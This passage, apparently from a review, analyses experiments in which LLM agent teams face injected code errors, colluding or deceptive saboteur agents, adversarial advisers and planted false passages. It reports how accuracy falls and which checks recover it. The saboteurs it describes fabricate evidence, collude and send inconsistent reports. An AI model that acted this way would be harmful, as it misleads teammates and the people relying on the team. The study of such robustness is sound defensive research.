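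The tie at 8% is misleading because it comes from one team's scores. The next table shows how many points higher each team scored when the errors were packed into fewer messages.

| Team | Dose of 8% | Dose of 12% |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | +7.9 | +14.6 |
| Self-collab | −26.8 | −9.8 |
| Camel | +7.9 | +8.5 |
| SPP | +5.5 | +7.9 |
| MAD | +0.6 | +11.8 |
| AgentVerse | +5.5 | +4.3 |
| Average | +0.1 | +6.2 |

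Five of the six teams did better at both doses when the errors were concentrated in fewer messages. Without Self-collab, the average advantage would be 5.5 points at 8% and 9.4 points at 12%, so the claim is better supported than the averages suggest. Six teams is still a small sample. If the two ways of spreading errors were equally harmful, at least five of six teams would still do better with fewer faulty messages about one time in nine. The two doses are also not independent tests, because they involve the same teams and problems.

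A plausible explanation is that spreading errors over more messages gives the coder fewer chances to send a clean correction and makes an error in the last version of the code more likely. Concentrating the errors in a few messages makes those messages worse, but adding errors to a function that already fails its tests doesn't lower accuracy further.

The drop in accuracy depends on the starting rates. When Pm and Pe both start at 0.2, tripling the share of faulty messages lowers accuracy by 13.0 points, and tripling the errors in each faulty message lowers it by 6.8. When every message is already faulty, tripling the errors in each lowers accuracy by 16.4 points. This drop is larger than 6.8 points because five times as many messages are faulty, so comparing it with the 13.0-point drop doesn't show which rate matters more.

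Self-collab's scores show the closest thing to a collapse in the experiment, and they are hard to explain. With a fifth of the coder's messages corrupted, the team solved 112 problems when 20% of the lines in those messages were wrong, 64 when 40% were, and 68 when 60% were. The drop from 112 to 64 is far too large to be sampling noise.

Corrupting a fifth of the messages lowered Self-collab's score by 37 points. If each problem depended on just one message from the coder, the loss could have been no more than about a fifth of the clean score, or 15 points. So either several messages per problem mattered, or those runs differed in some other way. Corrupting every message at Pe = 0.2 did almost exactly the same damage, leaving 40.90%, which makes a simple relation between the amount of corruption and the loss of accuracy unlikely for this team. Repeating these two settings would be more informative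 than testing another point anywhere else on the curve.

### Which teams kept their accuracy

At its highest setting, AutoInject corrupts every message from the faulty agent and replaces 60% of the lines. MAD solved 47.39% of the problems under this setting, about three quarters of its score without injected errors. AgentVerse kept about half of its score, Self-collab and SPP about a quarter each, and Camel a sixth. MetaGPT's score fell from 50.00% to 6.70%.

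A team's score without faults was a poor predictor of how well it withstood errors. Self-collab was the best team without faults and MAD was tied for fourth, but with every message corrupted, MAD was ahead at all three values of Pe. The share of faulty agents was also a poor predictor. MetaGPT lost the most even though only one in five of its agents was faulty, the lowest share among teams of fixed size, compared with one in three for MAD.

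The important difference is probably whether the deciding agent has another version of the code. MAD's judge also sees a function from the second debater, which AutoInject never touches, whereas MetaGPT's tester sees only the damaged function. But the judge doesn't always choose well. The team scored 47%, and if the judge had always ignored the faulty debater, it should have scored about the same as a single GPT-3.5 agent, which scored 58%.

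Three of MAD's scores (49.76%, 52.27% and 47.39%) do not correspond to a whole number of problems out of 164, so they probably come from a different number of problems or an average over several runs. The gap between MAD and MetaGPT is far too wide for this to change the ranking.

In the abstract of the published paper, Huang and colleagues report average drops across coding and three other tasks of 5.5% for teams with a leader or judge, 10.5% for peers and 23.7% for chains. An earlier version gave 9.2%, 26.0% and 31.2%, and the conclusion of the latest version still has old numbers, so the abstract is the better source to quote.

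In coding, the two teams with a leader or judge also did best when the largest share of messages was corrupted, but Self-collab, a chain, scored higher than both teams of peers. With only two teams of each form, the effect of structure is hard to separate from the teams' other differences, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. They kept each team's original code and roles, so the prompts differ along with the structure.

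### When more errors seem to help

Accuracy sometimes rises as more errors are injected. MetaGPT scored 50.00% without faults and 52.44% at the lowest level of corruption. When a fifth of messages were corrupted, MetaGPT, Self-collab and MAD all scored higher with 60% of the lines in those messages wrong than with 40% wrong.

Huang and colleagues attribute the second group of rises to errors being easier to notice. A function with two wrong lines may pass a quick review, but one with six looks broken, so another agent asks for a correction. The coder may then fix its own mistakes as well as the injected ones. In the trace that shows this, a function for Fibonacci numbers already returned 0 where it should have returned 1. AutoInject put an error in the next case, the second agent pointed out that error, and the coder fixed both.

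This could well happen when few messages are corrupted, since the correction then usually arrives undamaged. It also fits the results at Pm = 1.0, where every correction receives new errors and all six teams got steadily worse as Pe rose. Results from Zhou and colleagues support the more general idea that faults are dangerous when they are hard to notice. Of 8,335 failed runs with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of failure. That share was 76.2% among runs where the fault removed part of a message but left the rest readable.

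Sampling noise is the simpler explanation for the rises. With the smallest share of messages corrupted, MetaGPT solved 86 problems instead of 82. Even if it had gained four problems and lost none, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, one time in eight. It probably lost some problems and gained others, which would make the evidence even weaker.

The rises between Pe = 0.4 and Pe = 0.6 are no more convincing. MetaGPT gained seven problems, Self-collab and MAD gained four each, and the other three teams lost two or three each. This even split is what one would expect if the extra errors made no difference, and the overall gain is only seven problems out of 984 attempts. The data support only the claim that accuracy stopped falling between these two settings. One broken line is enough to fail a test, which would explain this without any extra corrections.

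Repeated runs would help to separate the two explanations, because agent teams' results can vary even when the setup stays the same. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) reports that two sessions of a coding task distributed among agents gave incompatible results with the same settings and model version, while a chained task gave nearly the same result each time. MetaGPT is a chain, so its agents may be fairly consistent, but AutoInject adds randomness when it selects messages. Huang's table has one score for each setting and no measure of spread.

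The conversation logs offer a more direct test of whether conspicuous errors prompt corrections. If they do, agents should ask for more corrections at Pe = 0.6 than at Pe = 0.4, and the extra requests should come on problems that the team went on to solve. The only published count of this kind is for Camel, and it doesn't separate results by Pe. With injected errors, the average length of successful conversations fell from 9.31 rounds to 8.89, while that of failed ones rose from 9.79 to 11.57. The errors seem to have led to more discussion, but mainly on problems that Camel still got wrong.

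### Errors of syntax and errors of meaning

Every result in the curve comes from semantic errors, which leave a line looking like valid code but make it compute the wrong thing. AutoInject can also produce syntactic errors, such as a missing colon or a misspelt word, which usually stop the program from running. These definitions follow the instructions used to generate the errors. The paper's main text instead defines syntactic errors as mistakes of logic or fact.

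Huang and colleagues classified a sample of 80 injected errors. The largest group was 23 indexing and range errors, followed by 20 mathematical errors and 12 errors of logic, such as a reversed condition. Nine affected the output format, six were faulty function calls and four gave a variable the wrong starting value. A reviewer needs to understand the problem to catch most of these semantic errors, whereas a compiler will find a syntax error such as a missing colon.

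With errors in a fifth of the lines of every message, the teams averaged 39.15% under semantic errors and 47.78% under syntactic ones.

| Accuracy (%) | MetaGPT | Self-collab | Camel | SPP | MAD | AgentVerse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50.00 | 76.20 | 62.20 | 65.20 | 62.20 | 72.60 | 64.73 |
| Semantic errors | 26.80 | 40.90 | 29.27 | 34.80 | 53.70 | 49.40 | 39.15 |
| Syntactic errors | 29.30 | 75.60 | 42.70 | 28.70 | 67.10 | 43.30 | 47.78 |

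Self-collab again accounts for most of the average difference between semantic and syntactic errors. It runs its code through an external compiler, and it solved only one fewer problem with syntactic errors, compared with 58 fewer with semantic errors. Among the other five teams, the average difference is only 3.4 points, and SPP and AgentVerse did worse with syntactic errors. The averages therefore overstate the evidence that semantic errors generally do more harm. There is much stronger evidence that a compiler protects a team against broken syntax, because the effect is very large and has an obvious explanation.

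Syntactic errors are easier to notice than semantic ones but do more damage when missed. A missing bracket makes a function fail every test, while a function with an off-by-one error may still pass them all if none checks the boundary. This may be why the two teams that did worse with syntactic errors lost so much accuracy, although the published scores aren't enough to confirm that explanation.

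MAD solved eight more problems when syntactic errors were injected than when they were not. As with MetaGPT's smaller gain, only the results for each problem could show whether the improvement is real. Eight problems solved only with the errors and none solved only without them would be hard to attribute to chance, but 20 and 12 would not.

### How much extra checking recovers

Huang and colleagues also tested two ways to repair the damage. The Challenger adds an instruction telling every agent to check incoming messages for deliberate errors. The Inspector is an additional agent that reads every message and rewrites those it judges to be wrong. The following results are for Self-collab, with AutoInject corrupting a fifth of the lines in every message from the coder.

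| Accuracy (%) | No extra checks | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| AutoInject | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |
| AutoTransform | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |

The two checks together recovered 93% of the accuracy lost to AutoInject and 96.4% of the accuracy lost to AutoTransform. The paper's abstract reports the second figure, which is the best case, for one team and one method of making an agent faulty. Still, that figure suggests that GPT-3.5 could detect most of these errors but didn't check for them under its normal instructions.

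The instructions for both checks are unusually direct, and agents with the Challenger are told that a vicious agent is taking part. This warning is false in the clean runs, where it lowered scores by at most 1.6 points, so false alarms seem to have been a minor problem. The results cover only one level of injected errors, so they don't show whether checking would help as much at Pe = 0.6 or would only make accuracy start to fall at a slightly higher error level.

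### Tests on newer models

Huang and colleagues varied the two rates only with GPT-3.5. They tested GPT-4o only at the default rates, where its teams lost about as much accuracy as the GPT-3.5 teams. This shows that a newer model still loses accuracy, but we would need results at other rates to know whether its accuracy curve bends in the same place.

Zhou and colleagues tested three newer model configurations with faults at chosen points in the conversation. Switching to another model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to a team with a second path for information rescued 19.3% to 27.0%. This is some reason to expect that newer models alone won't remove the damage. However, the tests varied the type and place of the fault, not the share of faulty messages, so they provide no curve to compare with Huang's.

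Later tests of corrupted messages often use only one level of corruption or vary something else. *Self-Adapting Group of Experts for Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) tests teams of nine agents, all using a small Qwen model, on reasoning benchmarks. A program replaces the final answer in every message from three of the agents with a fixed wrong one. The paper's proposed team beat a rival design by up to 5.8 points under this attack, but a test at one level can't show how either team's accuracy falls as corruption increases.

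*DIANOIA* (2026) does test several levels of corruption in the evidence that a checking step passes to the agents that review and combine the answers. Accuracy stayed between 91% and 93% until 25% of the evidence was corrupt, then fell to 88% at 30%. This curve looks like the opposite of Huang's because it is flat at first and falls later, and the drop could be mistaken for the start of a collapse.

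It is too early to draw that conclusion, because the last drop is only 3 to 5 points and there are no results for a higher dose. On a test of 164 problems, the difference between two independent scores near 90% would have a standard error of about 3.3 points, so a drop of this size could be due to chance. The faults also differ, since reviewers given misleading evidence can still read the original solutions, while a tester who receives damaged code may have nothing else to work from.

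Software for a better test of coding teams already exists. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that injects faults into messages between agents, model calls and tool calls. It records matching traces of the clean and faulty runs, but users still have to compare them by hand. With several repeats at each dose and more doses below 8%, these traces would show which problems changed from right to wrong and whether accuracy begins its steepest fall at the first error.

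## Changing the number of faulty members in teams that debate

Huang's coding experiments kept one faulty agent in each team and varied how often it made errors. Debate experiments usually vary the number of faulty agents instead, by fixing the size of the team and corrupting more of its members. Some keep a single adversary and add honest agents, but this design can't show how accuracy changes with the number of faulty agents.

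### One adversary in a growing team

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with a single adversary. Three copies of one model answered a multiple-choice question, then revised their answers twice after reading one another's, and the most common final answer became the team's answer. The experimenters gave one copy a wrong answer to defend and reminded it of that answer in every round. The questions, 100 from each of four sets, covered general knowledge (MMLU), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medical entrance exams (MedMCQA) and US Supreme Court cases (Scalr). The adversary lowered the team's accuracy by 10 to nearly 40 percentage points.

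A drop of that size does not require persuasion. If three agents are each right 80% of the time, turning one of them into a permanent wrong vote lowers the accuracy of a majority vote from 89.6% to 64.0%. Amayuelas and colleagues also make this calculation. Their round-by-round scores help separate the effect of the adversary's vote from the effect of its arguments, because the first-round vote includes the adversary's wrong answer before any agent has read another's response.

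| Accuracy of the vote with one adversary, first round → last round | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA | Scalr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.2% → 21.6% | 55.6% → 26.0% | 43.2% → 23.2% | 43.6% → 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.0% → 24.8% | 44.2% → 18.8% | 34.2% → 11.0% | 33.4% → 19.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 41.6% → 32.4% | 59.0% → 35.8% | 28.6% → 16.8% | 33.0% → 23.6% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 47.8% → 31.2% | 55.0% → 46.4% | 29.6% → 20.6% | 43.0% → 32.4% |
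| GPT-4o | 57.4% → 60.0% | 81.0% → 75.0% | 70.5% → 64.9% | 58.1% → 66.9% |

For GPT-3.5, the discussion lowered accuracy by 20 to 30 points beyond the loss from the adversary's wrong vote. The honest agents were switching to the adversary's answer. On TruthfulQA, the adversary's average agreement with its two teammates rose from 23% to 63%. For GPT-4o, the discussion lowered accuracy by at most 6 points, and accuracy rose on two of the four datasets.

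GPT-4o's good result is partly due to a weaker attack. On MMLU, the GPT-4o adversary gave the correct answer on 33% of questions in the first round, despite its instructions, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5 and 7% for Llama 3. The team therefore faced only about two thirds of the intended fault rate of one agent in three. Huang and colleagues found the opposite in coding, where GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at following instructions to sabotage, so experimenters need to measure compliance each time. The weaker attack does not fully explain GPT-4o's result, because on the Supreme Court questions its adversary gave the correct answer only 12% of the time in the first round, and the team still gained almost 9 points from debating.

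The experimenters also tried to make a single adversary more persuasive. They had it write several arguments in each round and had a second model pick the most convincing one. On TruthfulQA, this worsened the change in accuracy between the first and last rounds by about 7 points for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Giving the adversary background reading on the question had little effect.

Amayuelas and colleagues then varied the team size from two to six agents, still with one adversary. With two agents, accuracy was close to zero. Breaking ties at random would have let the honest agent win some of them, so ties probably went to the adversary. Accuracy rose as they added honest agents, as expected from the arithmetic of voting.

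Adding agents did not stop the adversary from persuading the others. Accuracy still fell from round to round, in about the same proportion at every team size. The adversary's vote counts for less in a larger team, but every honest agent still reads the adversary's arguments. Extra rounds did not help either. In debates of up to nine rounds, honest agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back.

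This design cannot show how accuracy depends on the number of faulty agents. Growing the team from two to six lowers the faulty share from one half to one sixth, but it also adds correct votes and gives every agent more correct arguments to read. Some of the improvement would probably occur without a faulty agent, and measuring how much would require testing teams of each size with no faulty agents.

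### One to three faulty members out of five

Liu and colleagues kept the team at five GPT-4o debaters and made one, two or three faulty. The debaters answered 100 factual questions, and each could search its own collection of documents. In a single round of debate, they read one another's answers, reasons and evidence and replied. A sixth GPT-4o agent, the orchestrator, handed out the task, then read the debaters' final reports and gave the team's answer.

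The table shows attack success rates among questions that the clean team got right. The counts are those that reproduce the published percentages, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from those counts.

| Faulty agents | Colluding | Independent | Different answers to different teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 14.81% (8 of 54), 8–27% | 7.55% (4 of 53), 3–18% | not tested |
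| 2 of 5 | 16.98% (9 of 53), 9–29% | 11.32% (6 of 53), 5–23% | not tested |
| 3 of 5 | 28.30% (15 of 53), 18–42% | 11.32% (6 of 53), 5–23% | 5.66% (3 of 53), 2–15% |

Adding a second colluding agent led to one more failure, and adding a third led to six more. This looks like the start of a steeper fall in accuracy once faulty agents are in the majority, but the evidence is weak. The difference between two and three colluders is 11 points, about 1.4 times its standard error if the two sets of runs are unrelated. When the faults are independent, the fall does not get steeper.

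The top row shows roughly how noisy the results are. A single faulty agent has nobody to collude with, so the two columns should be nearly the same, yet one attack succeeded eight times and the other four. That gap must come from chance or from the wording of the instructions, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge differed between types of attack. With three faulty agents, the gap between collusion and independence is nine questions, or about 2.2 standard errors, which is fair evidence that collusion does more harm.

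Faulty agents that told different teammates different things did the least damage to accuracy, although this behaviour is what makes traitors dangerous in the Byzantine generals problem. No general in that problem can see all the messages, but the orchestrator in these teams reads every final report. The faulty agents also weakened their attack by sending some correct answers. In a printed log, the three faulty agents each sent a first report naming the correct film to one honest agent and a wrong film to another. By the end, one of the faulty agents was also naming the correct film, so the orchestrator received three correct reports out of five.

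More rounds of debate made little difference. With three colluders, the attack success rate was 28.30% after one round, 26.92% after two and 33.33% after three, a difference of only a few questions.

### Why a faulty majority usually lost

If the team had decided by majority vote, three colluders out of five would have won every time, and the attack success rate would have been 100%. It was 28%, partly because honest agents rarely switched to a wrong answer. With three colluders, only 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer did so, which is consistent with three cases out of 92. That few switches can hardly account for 15 lost questions, so most of the damage must have happened when the orchestrator chose between the reports.

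Liu and colleagues believe that the orchestrator resisted because it compared the evidence behind the answers. It was instructed to inspect the evidence, and in one log it rejected three reports for relying on "fabricated sources". Another of their results is consistent with this explanation. When they planted false documents in three agents' collections, without telling the agents to mislead anyone, the attack succeeded on 32 of 53 questions (60.38%). That is twice the rate for three deliberate saboteurs, which had to make up evidence because they had no false documents to cite.

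Other logs fit less well. In a debate about the highest-grossing film, three colluders named *Avengers: Endgame*, and the orchestrator accepted that answer, citing majority agreement. The two honest agents had started with the right answer, *Avatar*, but switched to "inconclusive" and "ambiguous" after the debate, which left the orchestrator with no competing answer. Colluders can therefore win by making honest agents less certain, even if none of them adopts the false answer.

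The orchestrator may also have been able to answer some of the questions on its own, since it runs on the same model as the debaters. Two fairly easy tests would help to settle this. One is to show the orchestrator the final answers without the evidence. The other is to apply a plain vote to the existing reports and count how often the orchestrator did better than the vote.

### A faulty orchestrator and newer models

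When Liu and colleagues corrupted the orchestrator instead of the debaters, the attack succeeded on every question. This result was nearly guaranteed, because they told the orchestrator to ignore the reports and return a wrong answer they had chosen. Still, this one corrupted agent out of six did more than three times the damage of three colluding debaters, so researchers need to report which agents are faulty as well as how many.

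When the attack by three colluders was repeated with two newer OpenAI models, its success rate fell to 6.90% with GPT-5 (4 of 58 questions, with an interval of 3% to 16%) and 3.28% with GPT-6 Astra (2 of 61, with an interval of 1% to 11%). GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4o is about three standard errors, so it is probably real. The two newer models differ by only two questions. GPT-4o teams had one or two failures even when the faulty agents pursued other goals, so Astra's two failures may be unrelated to the attack.

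All the agents, including the saboteurs, switched to newer models at the same time. The orchestrators may judge evidence better, the honest agents may argue better, or the saboteurs may be less willing to mislead. Only the first two changes would protect a team from an outside attacker who uses a different model. Separating these explanations would require runs that change the model for one role at a time.

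### Zero to five adversaries around one deciding agent

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*. Five agents acted as advisers, each answering a question and giving a one-sentence reason. A sixth agent read the five responses in random order and decided. Between zero and all five of the advisers were instructed to argue for the same wrong option. The advisers did not read one another's answers, so the experiment tests the final decision without the debate that normally comes before it.

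Most of the questions come from BBQ, a test of social bias. Each question has three possible answers and a short passage about two people. In one version, the passage lacks the information needed to answer, so the right answer is "unknown", while in the other, the passage states the answer. With 2,836 questions about gender and 3,440 about race in each version, the standard error is below 1 point. Another 1,400 questions come from MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with ten options per question.

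| Accuracy (%) by number of adversaries | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, race, answer unknown | 99.04 | 98.90 | 98.72 | 88.20 | 47.38 | 23.66 |
| GPT-4o, race, answer stated | 99.24 | 98.95 | 97.50 | 79.16 | 59.65 | 51.63 |
| o4-mini, race, answer unknown | 99.01 | 98.81 | 98.60 | 66.77 | 54.74 | 27.76 |
| o4-mini, race, answer stated | 99.45 | 99.30 | 98.84 | 88.43 | 82.62 | 71.72 |
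| Qwen2.5 7B, race, answer stated | 90.73 | 85.81 | 83.28 | 76.19 | 67.94 | 57.01 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro science | 53.83 | 51.00 | 47.83 | 41.17 | 29.33 | 19.50 |

GPT-4o's results for race come closer to a collapse than any others in these debate studies. When the answer was unknown, the first two adversaries together lowered accuracy by a third of a point, and the next three lowered it by 75 points. Ko and colleagues conclude that most models withstood one or two adversaries and collapsed when a third gave the adversaries a majority.

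The full results only partly support a collapse in accuracy at three adversaries. The four sets of BBQ questions and the science and social-science parts of MMLU-Pro give 36 curves, one for each of six models on each set. The largest drop came with the third adversary in 10 curves, the fourth in 11 and the fifth in 14, with a tie in the remaining one. It never came with the first or second. Accuracy therefore falls faster once adversaries are in the majority, but there is no particular number at which it collapses. The decline is also more even for weaker models and harder questions. Qwen2.5 7B lost accuracy from the first adversary onwards, and GPT-4o's decline on science questions was fairly gradual.

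Accuracy would have fallen much more abruptly under a vote. GPT-4o advisers that are right about 99% of the time would win nearly every vote against two adversaries and lose every vote against three. With three adversaries, the deciding agent was still right on 79% to 88% of the race questions. Even when all five advisers were wrong, it was right on about half of the race questions with a stated answer. The decline is more gradual because the deciding agent can read the passage for itself, but this does not always prevent a steep drop. When Qwen2.5 14B had to judge whether a request needed an outside tool, a yes-or-no question, its accuracy was only 56% with one adversary, 41% with two and 9% with three, which is far below what guessing would give.

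In the same test, accuracy depended on the adversaries' model as well as their number. When the three adversaries used the smaller Qwen2.5 7B, the deciding agent scored 39% instead of 9%. On the BBQ questions, the same substitution raised its accuracy from 69% to 79%. Only the adversaries' model changed, and the tests of GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra lack such a comparison. The results suggest that a stronger model makes a more effective adversary, at least when it cooperates.

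Longer arguments from adversaries also did more harm. When a single adversary wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on BBQ questions with a stated answer fell by about 10 points. Adding a second adversary while limiting both to one sentence lowered accuracy on the same questions by 16 to 18 points. Experiments that limit every adviser to one sentence may therefore understate the harm from adversaries that write more.

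The instructions probably also exaggerated the effect. They told the deciding agent to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" and not to explain its reasons, so it might reasonably have treated the advisers as its main source. The o4-mini results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, because that model works through a problem before answering, and its accuracy still fell sharply with three adversaries when the answer was unknown. A fairer test would let the deciding agent solve the question before seeing the advice.

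### Honest agents that hold a false fact

A team can also be misinformed without having a saboteur. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, gave the same false passage to none, one, two or all of three debating agents. All the agents had the same honest instructions, and none was told that the passage might be wrong. The researchers tested three freely available models on factual questions that take several steps to answer, moral judgements, and WinoGrande, a set of two-option common-sense puzzles.

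The most useful part of the design is its baseline. For every debate, the experimenters also had three copies of the same model answer separately and took the majority answer. The same number of copies read the false passage in both setups, so any difference between the results comes from the discussion.

With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on the moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models. Two uninformed agents usually outvote one misinformed agent, so debate only gives that agent a chance to persuade them. With two or three misinformed agents, debate beat the vote by up to 24 points for GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS. Llama 3.3 gained less consistently, and on WinoGrande its debates remained less accurate than the vote. If debate seems to protect a team from one faulty member, the protection may therefore come entirely from the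 other members' votes.

Becker and colleagues found no point at which accuracy collapsed in the three-agent debates. With all three agents misinformed, accuracy was 14 to 47 points lower than in a debate with none misinformed. On WinoGrande, the first misinformed agent caused 25% to 28% of the total loss, slightly less than the one-third expected if each agent caused an equal loss. On the factual questions, it caused 8% to 35%, depending on the model.

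The experimenters also ran WinoGrande debates with five agents, of which zero to five had read the false passage. Accuracy was 75% to 87% when none had read it and 37% to 58% when all had. Guessing would give 50%, so the false passages misled some teams into doing worse than chance. These figures come from one run of 183 questions, which gives a standard error of about 3 to 4 points.

The slope is gentle partly because reading a false passage did not reliably make an agent wrong. With one misinformed agent in three, that agent gave the intended wrong answer in its first turn in only 30% to 64% of debates. At those rates, three misinformed agents would start with one or two wrong answers between them on average, and some debates would start with a correct majority. Averaging over these debates would produce a gradual slope even if accuracy fell sharply once a certain number of agents were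 wrong. The debates also used unusually strong passages, selected because two other models had judged them misleading. On the two-option tasks, these passages did three to seven times as much damage to a single agent as the rest.

When an uninformed agent disagreed with a teammate, it was no more likely to adopt the teammate's answer if that teammate was misinformed than if it was uninformed. False answers spread because misinformed agents disagreed with their teammates much more often, in 50% to 93% of pairs compared with 7% to 39% among uninformed agents. In the five-agent debates, only 10% to 36% of the misinformed agents that started out wrong had the right answer by the end, so when the uninformed majority won, it was mainly because it had more votes.

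Teammates adopted the false answer in 24% to 62% of cases when the misinformed agent spoke last in each round, but in only 0% to 17% when it spoke first. The team's decision rule can make this worse. Under what Becker and colleagues call consensus, the team returns the last speaker's final answer. With one misinformed agent, voting beat consensus by 6 to 13 points on the moral questions for every model. With all three misinformed, consensus did about as well as voting or better, by up to 9 points. Two teams with the same number of faulty members can therefore have quite different accuracy curves.

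When every agent was misinformed, adding a sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy under voting and 28 under consensus. The warning did not measurably reduce accuracy when the information was true. An extra agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never raised accuracy, probably because the debaters had already stated their answers. Amayuelas and colleagues had less success with a similar warning about deceptive teammates, which helped most but not all of their models. This may be because doubting a piece of information is easier than working out which teammate is lying.

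### Reversed votes and changed choices

The sharpest fall in any of these experiments occurs in a coordination game, mostly because of the game's rules. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, five agents take turns choosing Stag or Hare. Hare always earns 2 points. Stag earns 4 if at least three agents publicly choose it, and nothing otherwise. A program reverses the public choices of one to four corrupted agents and writes new justifications to match.

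The group publicly reached the three Stag choices it needed in 97.2% of rounds with one corrupted agent and in 12.3% with four, a drop of 85 points. However, a large drop can occur without any agent behaving differently. If all five agents always wanted Stag, one or two reversals would still leave at least three Stag choices, but a third would leave only two. Success would therefore go from certain to impossible between two and three corrupted agents.

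Based on the original choices, the group would have succeeded in 97.2% of rounds with one corrupted agent and 77.8% with four, a milder decline. Honest agents gradually chose Stag less often as corruption increased, and their choices tracked the false reports they could see.

Even the 12.3% resulted from the reversals. With four corrupted agents and one honest one, three public Stag choices are possible only if at least two of the corrupted agents originally chose Hare and the program changed their choices to Stag, making them appear to cooperate. If every agent had kept trying to cooperate, the public success rate would have been zero.

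These percentages pool uneven numbers of runs from seven models, and there were no runs of five agents without corruption, so the size of the behavioural change is uncertain. The arithmetic of the threshold does not depend on these data, and it also applies to a debate that ends in a majority vote. To find out whether honest agents start to adopt wrong answers at some number of faulty agents, an experimenter has to plot the honest agents' answers against that number, separately from the team's answers.

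## Tests of whether agent teams exceed the one-third limit

In the Byzantine generals problem, honest members are guaranteed to agree only if fewer than a third of the group is faulty. Some researchers report that teams of language-model agents can tolerate a much larger share of faulty members. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) go furthest, claiming in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that a team of seven stays reliable with six malicious members.

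### Six malicious members out of seven

Zheng and colleagues connected seven agents in six network shapes: a chain, a tree, a star, layers, a random network and a complete graph, in which every agent is connected to every other. The agents answered a question, read their neighbours' answers and revised their own. Ten questions came from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Another ten came from XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game.

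The honest agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and the malicious ones on the weaker GPT-3.5. The experimenters chose questions meant to separate the two models. They varied the number of malicious agents from one to six, but their tables give results only for six, so they don't show how accuracy changes as that number increases.

In the table, initial accuracy is the share of the seven agents' answers that were right before the agents communicated. Team accuracy is the share of the ten questions that the team got right.

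| Six of seven malicious | Arithmetic, initial | Arithmetic, team | Safety, initial | Safety, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 62.86% | 90% | 27.14% | 80% |
| Star, honest centre | 64.29% | 90% | 34.29% | 90% |
| Star, malicious centre | 71.43% | 80% | 22.86% | 10% |
| Random network | 70.00% | 80% | 30.00% | 30% |
| Layers | 68.57% | 70% | 32.86% | 90% |
| Tree | 67.14% | 70% | 32.86% | 30% |
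| Chain | 62.86% | 70% | 22.86% | 20% |

If all six supposedly malicious agents had answered wrongly, initial accuracy could not have exceeded one in seven, or 14.3%. In the complete graph, initial accuracy on arithmetic was 62.86%, or 44 right answers out of 70. The honest agent gave at most ten of those, so the other six gave at least 34 right answers out of 60, or 57%.

The paper lists no separate prompt for malicious agents, and its arithmetic prompt describes a helpful assistant that solves the problem step by step. The malicious agents were therefore less capable but not trying to sabotage the team. On average, only 2.6 of the seven answers to each question were wrong, and a simple majority vote can usually still produce the right answer at that error rate.

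Zheng and colleagues compare their language-model teams with teams of "traditional agents", whose answers they supplied directly. The traditional teams got every question right with two malicious members, or three in the complete graph, and none right with more. But the comparison is between a language-model team with six intended faults and a traditional team with two. In the star with a malicious centre, the language-model team began with 71.43% of its answers right, the same share as a traditional team with two malicious members. The traditional team got all ten questions right and the language-model team got eight. That difference is small, and the language models' mistakes may have clustered on a few hard questions, but there is no sign that language-model teams do better when both teams start with the same share of wrong answers.

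The safety questions provide better evidence, because most of the initial answers really were wrong. In the complete graph, a team that started at 27% accuracy ended at 80%. However, the right response to all ten questions was to answer them, so a team that never refused would score 100%. An agent may stop refusing just because it sees a colleague answer calmly. Adding some dangerous questions would show whether the agents had recognised the right response or only become more willing to answer.

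The samples are also tiny. Nine right answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

Even perfect accuracy would not have shown that these teams exceed the one-third limit on agreement, because with six malicious agents out of seven, the one honest agent has no other honest agent to disagree with.

### When all six are wrong

A later experiment in the same paper did reach the intended share of faulty agents. The honest agent ran on Llama 3.1 and the other six on Llama 3. Initial accuracy was 14.29% in every network, so one agent was right and six were wrong. The six Llama 3 agents ran with almost no randomness, so they probably gave the same wrong answer, which would make them equivalent to colluding faulty agents. A majority vote would then have scored zero, yet the team got all ten questions right in every network.

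The difference came from a confidence probe, a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. It works as follows:

1. An agent writes its answer, and a program records the activity in one middle layer of the model, averaged over the words of the answer.
2. The program compresses this record from about 4,096 numbers to 256.
3. A classifier, trained on answers already marked right or wrong, converts the 256 numbers into a confidence between 0 and 1.
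4. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if that answer has a higher confidence than its own.
5. The team returns the answer with the highest average confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

Under the last rule, one agent can defeat six.

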